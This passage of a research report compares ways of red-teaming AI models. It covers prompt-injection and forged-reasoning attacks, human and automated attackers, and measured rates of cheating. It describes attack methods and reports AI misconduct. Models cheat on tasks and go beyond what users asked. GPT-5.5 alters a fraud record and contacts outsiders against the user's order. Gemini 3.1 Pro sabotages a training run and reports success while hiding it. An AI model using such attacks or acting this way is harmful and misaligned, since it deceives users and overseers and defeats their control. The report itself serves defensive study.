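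- Beam search added random tokens and kept those that raised this probability.
- A version of TAP, the tree search described earlier, saw only Gemini's output. It judged near misses by how closely that output resembled the tool call the attacker wanted.

Gemini 2.0 had no defence against these attacks beyond its ordinary training. In every scenario, at least one method produced a text that worked in more than 70% of the test conversations. A highly successful attack could cost less than $10 to create.

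A fourth program then turned the successful attacks into many thousands of variants for training. The researchers ran the model on each variant with an added warning about private information, and kept the replies in which it ignored the attack and did what the user had asked. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on these examples and also used reinforcement learning. The training data included attacks on the email tool but none on the calendar tool.

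The researchers first tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The prompts involved five tools that were absent from Gemini 2.5's adversarial training. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% to 18%. The researchers then ran the three methods against Gemini 2.5 itself, so that each could adapt to the new model. The table shows how often the best attack from each method stole a passport number.

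| Method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, which is 47 percentage points according to the table, from an average of 89% to 42%. But a real attacker would choose the best method, and TAP still worked 94.6% of the time on the held-out calendar tool. TAP needed 2,160 queries to find its best attack on Gemini 2.5, half as many as on Gemini 2.0.

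After the training, attacks that relied on random tokens almost never worked, while attacks in ordinary language were much more successful. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater capability is partly responsible, because a model that is better at following instructions can also be better at following an attacker's. They acknowledge that testing only the old attacks would have led them to overestimate the model's robustness.

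These tests left out the safeguards in Google's products. The team also tried following the untrusted text with a warning not to reveal private information. With the warning, TAP's success rate on the calendar tool fell to 6.2% for Gemini 2.5. The warning alone had already cut the rate to 10.8% for Gemini 2.0, so in this scenario it reduced the attack's success far more than the training did. But the warning would be awkward in a real product, because some users want an assistant to send their passport number, to a travel agent for example.

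Google's results are a reason to give less weight to GPT-5.6's scores on stored attacks, including the 95.9% and the perfect score against people. The exercises in which GPT-Red adapted to the model are better evidence, but they don't rule out a result like Google's 94.6%, since a different search method might find attacks that GPT-Red missed.

### Outside tests of GPT-5.6

Gray Swan, a security company, runs public red-teaming contests and uses attacks from them to test models. Its results for GPT-5.6 are less encouraging than OpenAI's. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces a July 2026 comparison of an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts. The chance was 20.8% for GPT-5.5 and only slightly lower, at 20.0%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, the first model trained against the finished GPT-Red.

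The most robust version of GPT-5.6 also differs between tests. The middle column comes from OpenAI's test with known attacks on search and function calling.

| Version | GPT-Red's indirect injections, per attempt | Known attacks that succeeded | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 3.77% | 9.0% | 20.0% |
| Terra | 3.32% | 5.4% | 30.4% |
| Luna | 2.94% | 10.3% | 43.9% |

Luna does best against GPT-Red and worst against Gray Swan's attacks. One possible explanation is that the smaller models learned to recognise patterns in GPT-Red's attacks without becoming as cautious about tool results in general. That would be a form of overfitting, but nobody has tested the idea directly.

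For Sol, the two tests found similar success rates per attempt, 3.1% in Gray Swan's and 3.77% in OpenAI's. If each attempt independently had a 3.1% chance of success, at least one in 15 would succeed about 38% of the time, so Sol's weaknesses seem to be concentrated in certain scenarios. The tests' results differ on progress, since Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red's success fell with each release from GPT-5.3 onwards.

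The gains also don't seem to extend to jailbreaks. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6, without the filters that protect its products, on difficult jailbreaks that develop over several messages. Sol was about as resistant as GPT-5.5. OpenAI treats this as a rough indication because it is still changing the test. The result makes sense, since GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks.

With its filters in place, GPT-5.6 did well in an outside jailbreak test. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 resisted every attack FAR.AI tried, and it found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Costs varied by a factor of more than a hundred across the four models tested. Much of GPT-5.6's protection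 against jailbreaks may therefore come from its filters.

### Over-refusal and lost ability

A model can resist more attacks by doing less. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in its announcement and reports that it tested GPT-5.6's general abilities and its tendency to over-refuse, and found that normal abilities were unaffected. Neither the announcement nor the paper gives figures for over-refusal, so readers have to take the company's word for it. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI did publish figures for similar training on GPT-5-Mini, and found small losses in ordinary chat.

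Standard tests of over-refusal could also miss the most likely side effect. A model that has learned to distrust instructions in documents might ignore ones the user wants it to follow. For example, if Maria asks her assistant to reply to an email in the format the sender requested, the assistant has to follow the sender's instruction. A benchmark of harmless questions that sound dangerous wouldn't detect a failure to do so.

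GPT-5.6 doesn't seem to have become more cautious in general. In agentic coding, it was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted, including by taking actions nobody had asked for. OpenAI describes the rates as low and does not attribute the increase to the training against GPT-Red. Still, a model can get better at ignoring third parties' instructions while getting worse at staying within the user's.

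Users may still get more refusals because of the filters. OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity for GPT-5.6 Sol than for earlier models. The company accepts that this causes trouble for legitimate users and lets them retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

Google gives slightly more specific evidence on whether adversarial training makes a model less capable. An adversarially trained version of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1392 on LMArena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between replies. That score matched other top models at the time, which suggests the training did no serious damage. But Google didn't publish the score of an otherwise identical model without the training, and votes on chat replies are weak evidence of how an assistant handles legitimate instructions in an email.

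### How current models compare

OpenAI's newer models appear to have improved further. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones in OpenAI's tests of October 2026. If OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol the same way, the failure rate for direct injections fell from 0.05% to 0.01%, while the rate for indirect ones, which matter more for agents, fell proportionally less, from 3.77% to 2.87%.

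The best recent comparison by outsiders is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which launched in December 2026. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, and publishes every result. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon resisted prompt injection best, with attackers compromising them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks. Anthropic's models were close behind, and NVIDIA's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%.

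In a contest that Gray Swan ran in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable of 13 models, with 8.5% of attacks succeeding, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust. Gemini has since gone from last to first, but the tests differ, so we can't tell from the figures how much it improved.

In another test, a Gray Swan contest in late November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest of 24 models to break, and 0.3% of attack attempts against it succeeded. That per-attempt rate can't be compared with the tracker's figures for 15 attacks.

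Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had led Gray Swan's comparison in July, with attacks succeeding in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts and 0.2% on a single attempt. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own test of browser agents. Safeguards around the model can greatly affect such results. VentureBeat reported that an attacker had hijacked an earlier Anthropic browser agent in 31.5% of attempts, also across 129 environments, before the safeguards engaged.

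VentureBeat warned against comparing that 31.5% with the 0.963 that OpenAI had published for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's attacker adapted to the model, while OpenAI measured resistance to known attacks on a single kind of tool. OpenAI's score for GPT-5.5 also changed to 1.000 in the GPT-5.6 system card, on what appears to be the same test. OpenAI explains that it compares against recent versions of its older models, whose scores can differ from those at launch. A difference of a few points between two generations may therefore mean little.

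More realistic tasks may expose further weaknesses. PromptArmor, a security company, attacks models during long pieces of office work, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. Its *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider tested. The company also claims that its benchmark is the only one known to have broken Gemini 4 Carbon, a claim that doesn't fit with Gray Swan's rate of 2.5%. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses.

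### An attack without an instruction

Even a perfect score covers only the kinds of attack in the test. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes how Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test its coding agent, Claude Code. The firm ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 runs succeeded. If the runs were independent, that would be good evidence of a failure rate below about 0.4% for attacks of this kind. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried a new attack, which worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample.

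Rehberger built a website that led the agent to download an archive of files. The agent refused to run the unknown program inside and wrote its own script to read the files. But it ran the script in the attacker's folder, where the script loaded a planted file in place of a standard component.

The website never told Claude Code to do anything harmful, so Willison agreed with a reader that this was not a classic prompt injection and called it a "confused environment attack". Training a model to ignore planted instructions is unlikely to stop an attack that contains none. The agent would have to learn that its own harmless script can become dangerous in the wrong folder, or the developer would have to run such scripts where they can't reach anything valuable.

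## How do automated and human red-teaming compare?

GPT-Red far outperformed human red-teamers in OpenAI's 2026 test, but in a 2025 study people outperformed an automated attacker. Automated attackers improved between the two studies, but much of the difference in results comes from what each study counted as a success.

### GPT-Red against the 2025 contestants

According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for people who took part in Gray Swan's public contest in late 2025. OpenAI rebuilt the contest's scenarios on its own systems and ran GPT-Red on them.

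*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the original contest. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models. Each scenario was a half-finished conversation with a slot for the contestant's text, such as the body of an email. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent messages, and the contestant has to make the assistant mark an email about a critical deadline as read. A program checked whether the assistant had done so. In most scenarios, a language model also checked that the assistant's reply gave the user no hint of what had happened.

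The two sides had different kinds of access. The column for GPT-Red describes its usual arrangement.

| | People in the contest | GPT-Red |
|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | The whole conversation, the exact action to trigger, and the tools the agent had used so far | The goal, the user's latest message, and the text that the attack would replace or alter |
| Feedback | The agent's response, plus a verdict on any attack they submitted | Sometimes everything the agent did, often with the probabilities of its tokens, and comments from judge models |
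| Tries | Any number of trial runs before a submission | A limited number of trial runs before a submission |

The human red-teamers knew more about each scenario than GPT-Red did, but GPT-Red learned more from each failure. Wallace and colleagues chart how GPT-Red's success grew with the number of queries, but they don't state the query limit in their description of the test.

They also tested GPT-5.5, the model they had trained to create GPT-Red. When it wrote a single attack without seeing how GPT-5.1 reacted, it did about as well as people on average. It did much better when it could try out its attacks, and GPT-Red did better still. The gap between 13% and 84% is therefore due to both the chance to experiment and GPT-Red's training.

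The 13% can't be the share of scenarios that the contestants broke between them, which probably explains the odd result that one blind attempt by GPT-5.5 matched people who were free to revise their attacks. Dziemian and colleagues saved up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, and their collection has 109 for GPT-5.1. Twelve scenarios could supply at most 108, so people must have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main contest, or 35%.

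It is more likely the average success rate of individual human attacks when OpenAI reran them on GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues describe removing the human-written attack from each environment and having a model write a new one, which fits this reading. Contestants had written many of the saved attacks for other models. If OpenAI used those too, the closest equivalent is GPT-5.5's single blind attempt, and the two did about equally well.

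Other differences could have favoured GPT-Red. The organisers added GPT-5.1 only for the contest's last stage, and it received fewer attempts than any other model. They ran it with reasoning switched off, and most human attacks counted as successful only if the agent complied without mentioning them. Wallace and colleagues don't say whether their replica kept either condition.

They add that the result does not make GPT-Red universally better than people, who may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it would not. Still, GPT-Red had a very high success rate on scenarios it had not trained on. The comparison is good evidence that it can break a given scenario quickly, but doesn't reliably show how much a motivated crowd would miss.

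### One attacker or five hundred

Human red-teamers outperformed automated attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The paper's team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and its lead author, Milad Nasr, later worked on GPT-Red. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which originally had reported attack success rates near zero. By adapting their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

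More than 500 people competed for $20,000 across 40 challenges. They wrote text for an agent to encounter in a tool result and watched the agent's reasoning and actions as it ran. Shorter successful attacks earned more points. The automated attacker was an evolutionary search guided by scores and comments from a critic model. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the people collectively succeeded 100% of the time.

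Scoring the contestants collectively makes a large difference, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of them succeeded. If twenty people each have an independent 13% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one will succeed about 94% of the time. The same group could therefore score 13% if a study averages over people and 94% if it counts scenarios that anyone broke. The second figure matters more to a company worried about attackers on the open internet, since one person can find an attack and thousands can copy it. A company deciding how to spend its testing budget would want to know the number of new failures found per dollar or per hour, which neither study reports.

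The search from 2025 was also a weaker attacker than GPT-Red, which had extensive training. I think GPT-Red would probably beat the search on the same challenges, but that result would not show whether GPT-Red could match 500 people.

### People with scripts and people without

In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of automation, in which people write programs to send their attacks. They work at Dreadnode, which builds automated red-teaming tools and runs Crucible, a free website where people practise attacking AI systems. They analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 Crucible challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. A typical challenge was to get a chatbot to reveal a secret in its instructions. Users could write a program or type their attacks into a chat window.

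Users solved the challenge in 69.5% of cases where they automated at least some of their work and in 47.6% of cases where they worked entirely by hand. A case is one user working on one challenge, over any number of attempts. Only 347 cases, about 5% of the total, involved automation. Of these, 160 were purely automated and 187 mixed automated and manual sessions.

The difference is hard to interpret because users decided for themselves whether to automate. Those who can write such a program are probably more skilled and more persistent than the average visitor. Someone who types two messages and leaves counts as a manual failure, but few people would write a program and then leave so soon. Both effects make automation look better than it is.

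A third effect instead makes automation look less successful than it is. People tend to automate the harder challenges, because there is little need to write a program for one that takes five minutes by hand. Comparing results within each challenge removes much of this problem. Automation still led on most challenges, for example by 95% to 84% on bear4, but it trailed by 27% to 33% on extractor. On some challenges, only one or two automated approaches succeeded, so the results for those individual challenges mean little.

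Automated sessions also involved more attempts. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. The automated average can't be right for all 868 automated sessions, because they would then contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice as many as the whole dataset. If the manual average is correct, the automated sessions averaged at most about 72 attempts. Even that maximum would be about nine times the manual average, so much of automation's advantage may come from making more attempts.

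People working by hand were faster when they succeeded. The paper reports that they were typically 5.2 times faster, although its median times of 1.5 minutes for manual work and 11.6 minutes for automated work give a factor of almost eight. On one challenge, manual solutions took 3.9 minutes and automated ones 25.8. Mulla and colleagues warn that selection also affects these times, since people who succeed quickly by hand have no reason to automate. Researchers would have to assign users at random to work with or without a program to separate the effect of the method from that of the people who choose it.

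### Will people fall behind?

Even if people can keep up with automated attackers today, they may find future models harder to fool. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues tried to predict how quickly that might happen. They tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target models on 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, using PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and a persuasion-based method. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that the attackers wouldn't refuse.

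More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The team measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of mostly academic knowledge. Their typical trend is

$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{ASR})=1.73\,\big[\mathrm{logit}(a)-\mathrm{logit}(t)\big]-0.79$$

where $a$ and $t$ are the scores of the attacker and the target, ASR is the share of requests on which an attack succeeds, and $\mathrm{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

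Panfilov and colleagues assumed a score of 89.8% for a human attacker. The formula then predicts that the attacker will succeed on 64% of requests against a target that scores 80%, 31% against one that scores 89.8%, and 11% against one that scores 95%. They conclude that human red-teaming will become less effective as models improve.

No people took part in this experiment, and there are good reasons to doubt the forecast. A person's ability to manipulate a model may have little to do with how well they answer multiple-choice questions. The attacking models' success correlated more strongly with their scores in social sciences than in science and engineering, which suggests that persuasion matters. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people also learn from each other and carry tricks from one task to the next, and that a weak model with special training might do better than the trend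 predicts. RL-Hammer, the small attacker that usually beat GPT-5, seems to be such a model.

The contest data offer a partial test of the forecast with human attackers. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's score on difficult science questions with how often people broke it. Models with higher scores were slightly harder to break, but the correlation was weak (−0.31) and could easily have been due to chance. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time on Kimi K2, although the two models had similar scores. A model's training seemed to matter more than its general ability. The contest tested prompt injection rather than jailbreaks, so it doesn't refute the forecast, but it suggests that human red-teamers won't become useless simply because models get better at answering difficult questions.

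### Who found the fake chain-of-thought attack?

OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering the fake chain-of-thought attack, in which planted text imitates the target's private reasoning. That would be good evidence that an automated attacker can invent a new kind of attack, but people had the same idea, which complicates the history.

In August 2025, OpenAI launched a public competition to find flaws in its open model gpt-oss-20b. Charles Ye and Jasmine Cui won a prize with an attack they called chain-of-thought forgery. Another participant, Durner, describes their own entry in the blog post *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. It added made-up deliberations to a user's message. In one, a user with a lucky coin was allowed to receive restricted information. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago also attacked gpt-oss-20b with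 forged reasoning, sometimes repeating it up to 1,500 times.

After MIT Technology Review published its article on GPT-Red, Ye and Cui's team told the magazine about their work. OpenAI replied that GPT-Red had found its version before the team first mentioned theirs in a blog post. OpenAI's paper has since acknowledged the team's work as concurrent. The published account gives no date for GPT-Red's discovery, so outsiders can't check who was first.

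By the end of 2025, contestants were using fake reasoning widely. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks in Gray Swan's contest into 27 strategies, and fake reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3% over 13,878 uses. Several older strategies were close behind, at about 4%.

The episode suggests that automated attackers can do more than vary what people have already found. It also shows that a small team without OpenAI's computing power could find the same weakness.

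In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), the outside team went on to investigate why the attack works. They had a language model write forged reasoning for 313 harmful requests. The bare requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time on six OpenAI models. With the forged reasoning added, the requests succeeded about 60% of the time on average. Absurd justifications in the forged reasoning, such as that the user was wearing a green shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones.

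The style mattered much more. When the researchers reworded the forgeries to remove the target's characteristic way of reasoning but kept the argument the same, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. This suggested that a model recognises its own reasoning by its style rather than by the markers that show where each piece of text came from.

Researchers trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to identify whether the model was treating text as, for example, a user's message or its own reasoning. They put identical passages of web text inside different markers, so the classifier could learn only what the markers changed. They then gave the model a conversation in which all the text was marked as a user's message, including some written in the style of private reasoning. The classifier still gave the reasoning-style text an 85% probability of being the model's own reasoning.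 In 1,000 attempts to steal data from an agent, the attacks that caused the least confusion of this kind succeeded 2% of the time, and those that caused the most succeeded 70% of the time.

GPT-Red isn't rewarded for understanding why an attack works, so its training doesn't encourage it to look for an explanation like this. Such an explanation helps in judging a repair. GPT-5.6 resists nearly all of the fake reasoning in OpenAI's test, but it could do so by recognising where text came from or by memorising what such attacks look like. Ye and colleagues argue that current defences rely mostly on memorisation, which would leave them open to a forgery in an unfamiliar style.

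### What people still add

Human testers contribute most clearly by noticing harms that nobody had thought to test for. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes how testers of GPT-4o's speech mode found that the model sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's own voice. An automated attacker could have searched for this, but only after someone had realised it could happen and made it a goal. GPT-Red gets its goals from people or from environments they have built. In the vending machine test, for instance, OpenAI's researchers gave it three specific goals.

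Companies also need people to decide which harms to test for. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* says that Microsoft's red team works with the company's Office of Responsible AI to define the categories it tests. A model can suggest categories, but the company is still responsible for any omissions.

People have also supplied many of the attack strategies that programs now use. Panfilov and colleagues list several that did not arise naturally from automated methods, including spreading a request over a conversation, putting it in the past tense and splitting it into harmless-looking parts. In Gray Swan's contest, one person wrote a template that presented the agent's situation as a simulation. With small changes, it worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. However, people rarely find the gibberish strings that gradient-based search produces.

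Long conversations are a weaker reason to use human red-teamers than they first appear. MIT Technology Review reports that GPT-Red is not very good at attacks that need a back-and-forth with the target, which human attackers would have few problems with. But OpenAI plans to train it more on such attacks, and other programs already conduct long conversations. In Panfilov and colleagues' tests, automated Crescendo, which attacks over several turns, did worse overall than PAIR and TAP with the same number of queries, but better on some of the more robust targets.

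GPT-Red is still fairly weak at using images, but it has produced a convincing coffee receipt with a malicious address on it. In the contest, people also had less success against agents that work from screenshots (3.1% of attempts) than against agents that use text-based tools (4.8%). Neither result compares people and programs on the same image task, so a lasting human advantage remains unproven.

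Specialist knowledge is harder to replace. Scientists helped OpenAI test its o1 models on plans for biological experiments and on laboratory safety, where a layperson could not tell a dangerous answer from a confident mistake. Local knowledge matters for similar reasons. A Yoruba speaker can translate prompts, though switching languages was one of the least effective tricks in the contest, with a success rate of 1.9%. They can also recognise a local slur or a rumour that could start a fight, which an automated judge might classify as harmless.

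People also have to check whether attacks that appear to succeed really do. Nasr and colleagues verified all their attacks by hand to make sure none merely exploited the scoring system. Human judges disagree about borderline cases, as the section on judges described, but they can notice when a score no longer measures what the test was meant to measure.

### Does an attacker share its target's blind spots?

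GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and trained mostly by attacking other models in the same family. Models in a family learn from much of the same data, so they may miss the same kinds of attack. If GPT-Red never tries some kind of attack, OpenAI's defender models won't train on it and may not recognise it when someone else uses it.

A shared background can also help an attacker. Ye and colleagues' experiment with style suggests that forged reasoning works best when it sounds like the target's own, and a model closely related to the target should be able to imitate that style easily. When Dziemian and colleagues reran saved attacks on all the models, fake reasoning succeeded slightly less often than the best strategies, perhaps because models from different companies format their reasoning differently. An attacker from another model family might find weaknesses that GPT-Red misses but be worse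 at forging reasoning.

None of the comparisons described here isolates the effect of the attacker and target sharing a model family. Wallace and colleagues compare GPT-Red with people and with its own parent model, so an attack that both GPT models overlooked would show up only if people had found it. Gray Swan found that GPT-5.6 was barely harder to break than GPT-5.5. Blind spots in GPT-Red could explain this, but so could GPT-5.6 overfitting to the kinds of attack GPT-Red tends to use, which could happen with an attacker from any family.

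Panfilov and colleagues used attackers from several model families, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen, and found that capability predicted success well. But their analysis concerns how often attacks worked, and two attackers with the same success rate could have entirely different blind spots, meaning attacks they never try.

The contest suggests that many weaknesses are common to all model families. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. An outside attacker would therefore probably find many of the same weaknesses as GPT-Red. To measure how much their findings would differ, a company could train equally capable attackers from different families against one defender, then count the failures that only one of them found. Comparing them with human testers would also be useful, though people who read the same websites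 about jailbreaking can miss the same weaknesses too.

### The limits of human testing

Human red-teaming contests can produce successful attacks for little prize money. Gray Swan's contest produced 8,648 for $40,000, or less than $5 each. That figure excludes the cost of building the scenarios, running the models and checking the results, but it shows that cost per attack isn't always the main obstacle.

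A bigger problem is that human red-teaming produces few successful attacks, especially against a robust model. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, and roughly 60 (0.5%) succeeded. The successful attacks are valuable for finding weaknesses but far too few to train on by themselves.

Much of the activity in a contest also comes from a few participants. The 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88% of the activity in Gray Swan's contest. On Crucible, one user made 37,698 attempts, more than a sixth of the total, while 41% of users never solved a challenge. Such contests attract people who enjoy breaking chatbots and have the time for it. They are less likely to attract a nurse who would recognise bad medical advice, or someone with little experience of computers who might expose a failure by accident.

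People get tired and can drop a good idea before finding the wording that works. The median Crucible user made 18 attempts altogether. In one challenge, a program took 614 attempts to get a chatbot to reveal the contents of a hidden database table. Mulla and colleagues think someone working by hand would probably have abandoned that approach after a few dozen failures.

The psychological toll of red-teaming depends on the subject. A tester who tries to make an agent forward an invoice sees only office email, but one who tests for child abuse or self-harm has to read what the model produces when an attack works. Automation can reduce the amount of this material people see, but it can't eliminate their exposure while companies rely on people to check the automated judges. Those who check samples may also see a higher concentration of the worst replies.

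NIST, the US standards agency, describes public competitions as a unique way to assess how secure AI systems are under attack. Its AI centre worked with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies on Gray Swan's contest. Hundreds of outsiders competing for money resemble real attackers more closely than a company's own staff do, even if a few of the competitors do most of the work.

### Combining people and programs

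OpenAI sometimes gives GPT-Red an attack a person came up with and asks it to find all the variations. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red follows examples and general advice on strategy well. Suppose a tester notices that Maria's email assistant tends to trust anything that looks like a delivery receipt. GPT-Red could try the idea in attachments, calendar entries and shared documents, with different goals, and work out which versions succeed most often. This would turn the tester's one observation into thousands of training examples.

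Ye and colleagues took much the same approach. They came up with the idea of forging a model's reasoning, then used a language model to write a forgery for each request, without having to refine the attacks by hand.

People can also improve an automated attack by including a description of the defence in its input. Nasr and colleagues attacked a defence called MELON, which runs an agent a second time with a harmless request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions again. Their automated search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% of the time with a full description. They recommend that companies give human red-teamers the same details, because a defence that works only while its design stays secret may not work for long.

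Mulla and colleagues also recommend mixing the two, with people choosing promising approaches and programs testing them thoroughly. Their own figures don't clearly support this. Users who combined manual and automated sessions solved 63.1% of their challenges, while those who used only automation solved 76.9%. The mixed group may have done worse because people often switched methods when the first one failed, which would happen most on hard challenges, so the lower rate doesn't show that combining the methods is harmful.

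Training a model on variations of one person's idea can still lead to overfitting, so a company needs a steady supply of new ideas. It could get them from contests, specialists and reports of real attacks, and it could reward testers for finding different kinds of attacks rather than for how many attacks succeed.

Jessica Ji, a researcher at Georgetown University, told MIT Technology Review that it would be useful to know where human testing is most needed. Automated results can help identify those places. In the subset that Nasr and colleagues examined, the automated search failed 31% of the time, while people succeeded every time. A company that treated those failed searches as evidence of safety would have been wrong each time, and would do better to have its human testers start with those cases.

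## Can the same methods fix failures that no attacker provokes?

The same methods can largely fix failures that no attacker provokes, provided someone has found a way to measure them. A company can search for these failures automatically, have a model score them, and train against the scores, much as it does with attacks. Measuring them is harder because there is no attack whose success a program could check, and because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

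When an attacker hides an instruction in Maria's newsletter, the failure has a clear sign: an invoice goes to an outside address. Suppose instead that Maria asks her assistant about her hopeless plan to open a shop, and it calls the plan brilliant. Nobody has attacked the assistant, and its reply contains nothing forbidden. To score the reply as flattery, a judge has to know that the plan is bad, and ideally that the assistant would have said so to a less enthusiastic user. Deception is even harder to score, because a false statement may be an honest mistake.

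The right behaviour can also be hard to specify. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, distinguish harmful compliance, in which a model carries out a harmful request, from agentic misalignment, in which it acts on its own motive against the user's instructions. In one of their simulations, GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of a startup founder who has paid himself $35,000 while closing the company. In one run, the founder asked the model to tidy a spreadsheet, and it replaced the line recording the payment with a vague one. In another, it reported the payment to a lawyer and warned the investors, although the founder had told it to stop. The researchers count both as failures. A rule against helping with fraud would cover only the first failure, and a rule to obey the user would make that failure worse.

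Training itself can cause failures that no attacker provokes, as it did with Hacker Opus, which learned to cheat on broken tasks. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that a habit of cheating on minor tasks suggests more serious problems when the stakes are higher.

### How often current models cheat

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, which supplied the recent prompt injection results, also measures cheating. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and controls what it publishes, though it also sells private evaluations to AI companies (Gray Swan, 2026). According to iAfrica, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

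OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places, although two Google models had been the best at resisting prompt injection. Learning to ignore injected instructions evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will work honestly.

Even the lowest rate could matter in practice. An agent that cheats on 0.8% of opportunities, independently each time, has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100.

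The figures also depend heavily on the test. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has its own measure, CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports CheatBench results of 11% for Opus 5.5, 39% for the runner-up, Muse Spark 1.3, and 78% for Grok. If CheatBench included OpenAI's models, they did no better than 39%, whereas Gray Swan ranks them first. The two organisations may have tested different versions, but their tests probably also offer models different shortcuts.

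Both figures may be too low in one respect. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to look for cheating in its own evaluations and treats the results as lower bounds because the model can miss cases.

A researcher at the Center for AI Safety told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes help. But *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, reports that agents sometimes ignore such instructions even while mentioning them in their reasoning.

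### Simulating the whole situation

To catch a model misbehaving unprovoked, a tester needs a situation that gives the model the opportunity. Building one by hand means inventing a company, its emails and its software. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a tool that has a language model build these situations.

A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences. An "auditor" model then writes the target's system message, plays the user, and invents tools and their outputs. It can rewind the conversation and try another approach if the first doesn't work. Afterwards a judge model picks out quotations from the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on 36 scales, such as deceiving the user and self-preservation. Collecting the quotations first makes the judge less likely to invent events.

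Petri's auditor resembles the attackers in earlier sections, but it can ruin the test by pushing the target too hard. Early versions sometimes pressured the target until it misbehaved, which reveals little about what the target would do on its own. Others gave up after one refusal. Anthropic rewrote the auditor's instructions several times to find a balance and calls the result imperfect.

Lynch and colleagues used Petri for a scenario about sabotage. The target is a research agent at an AI company, and its team plans to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. Old messages show that the agent objected, that the project lead overruled it, and that the training run starts at 22:00. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro found that the training program would load a file from a certain folder without checking it, and put a file full of zeros there. The training finished normally but removed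 nothing, and Gemini reported success without mentioning the file. It admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked directly whether anything had changed.

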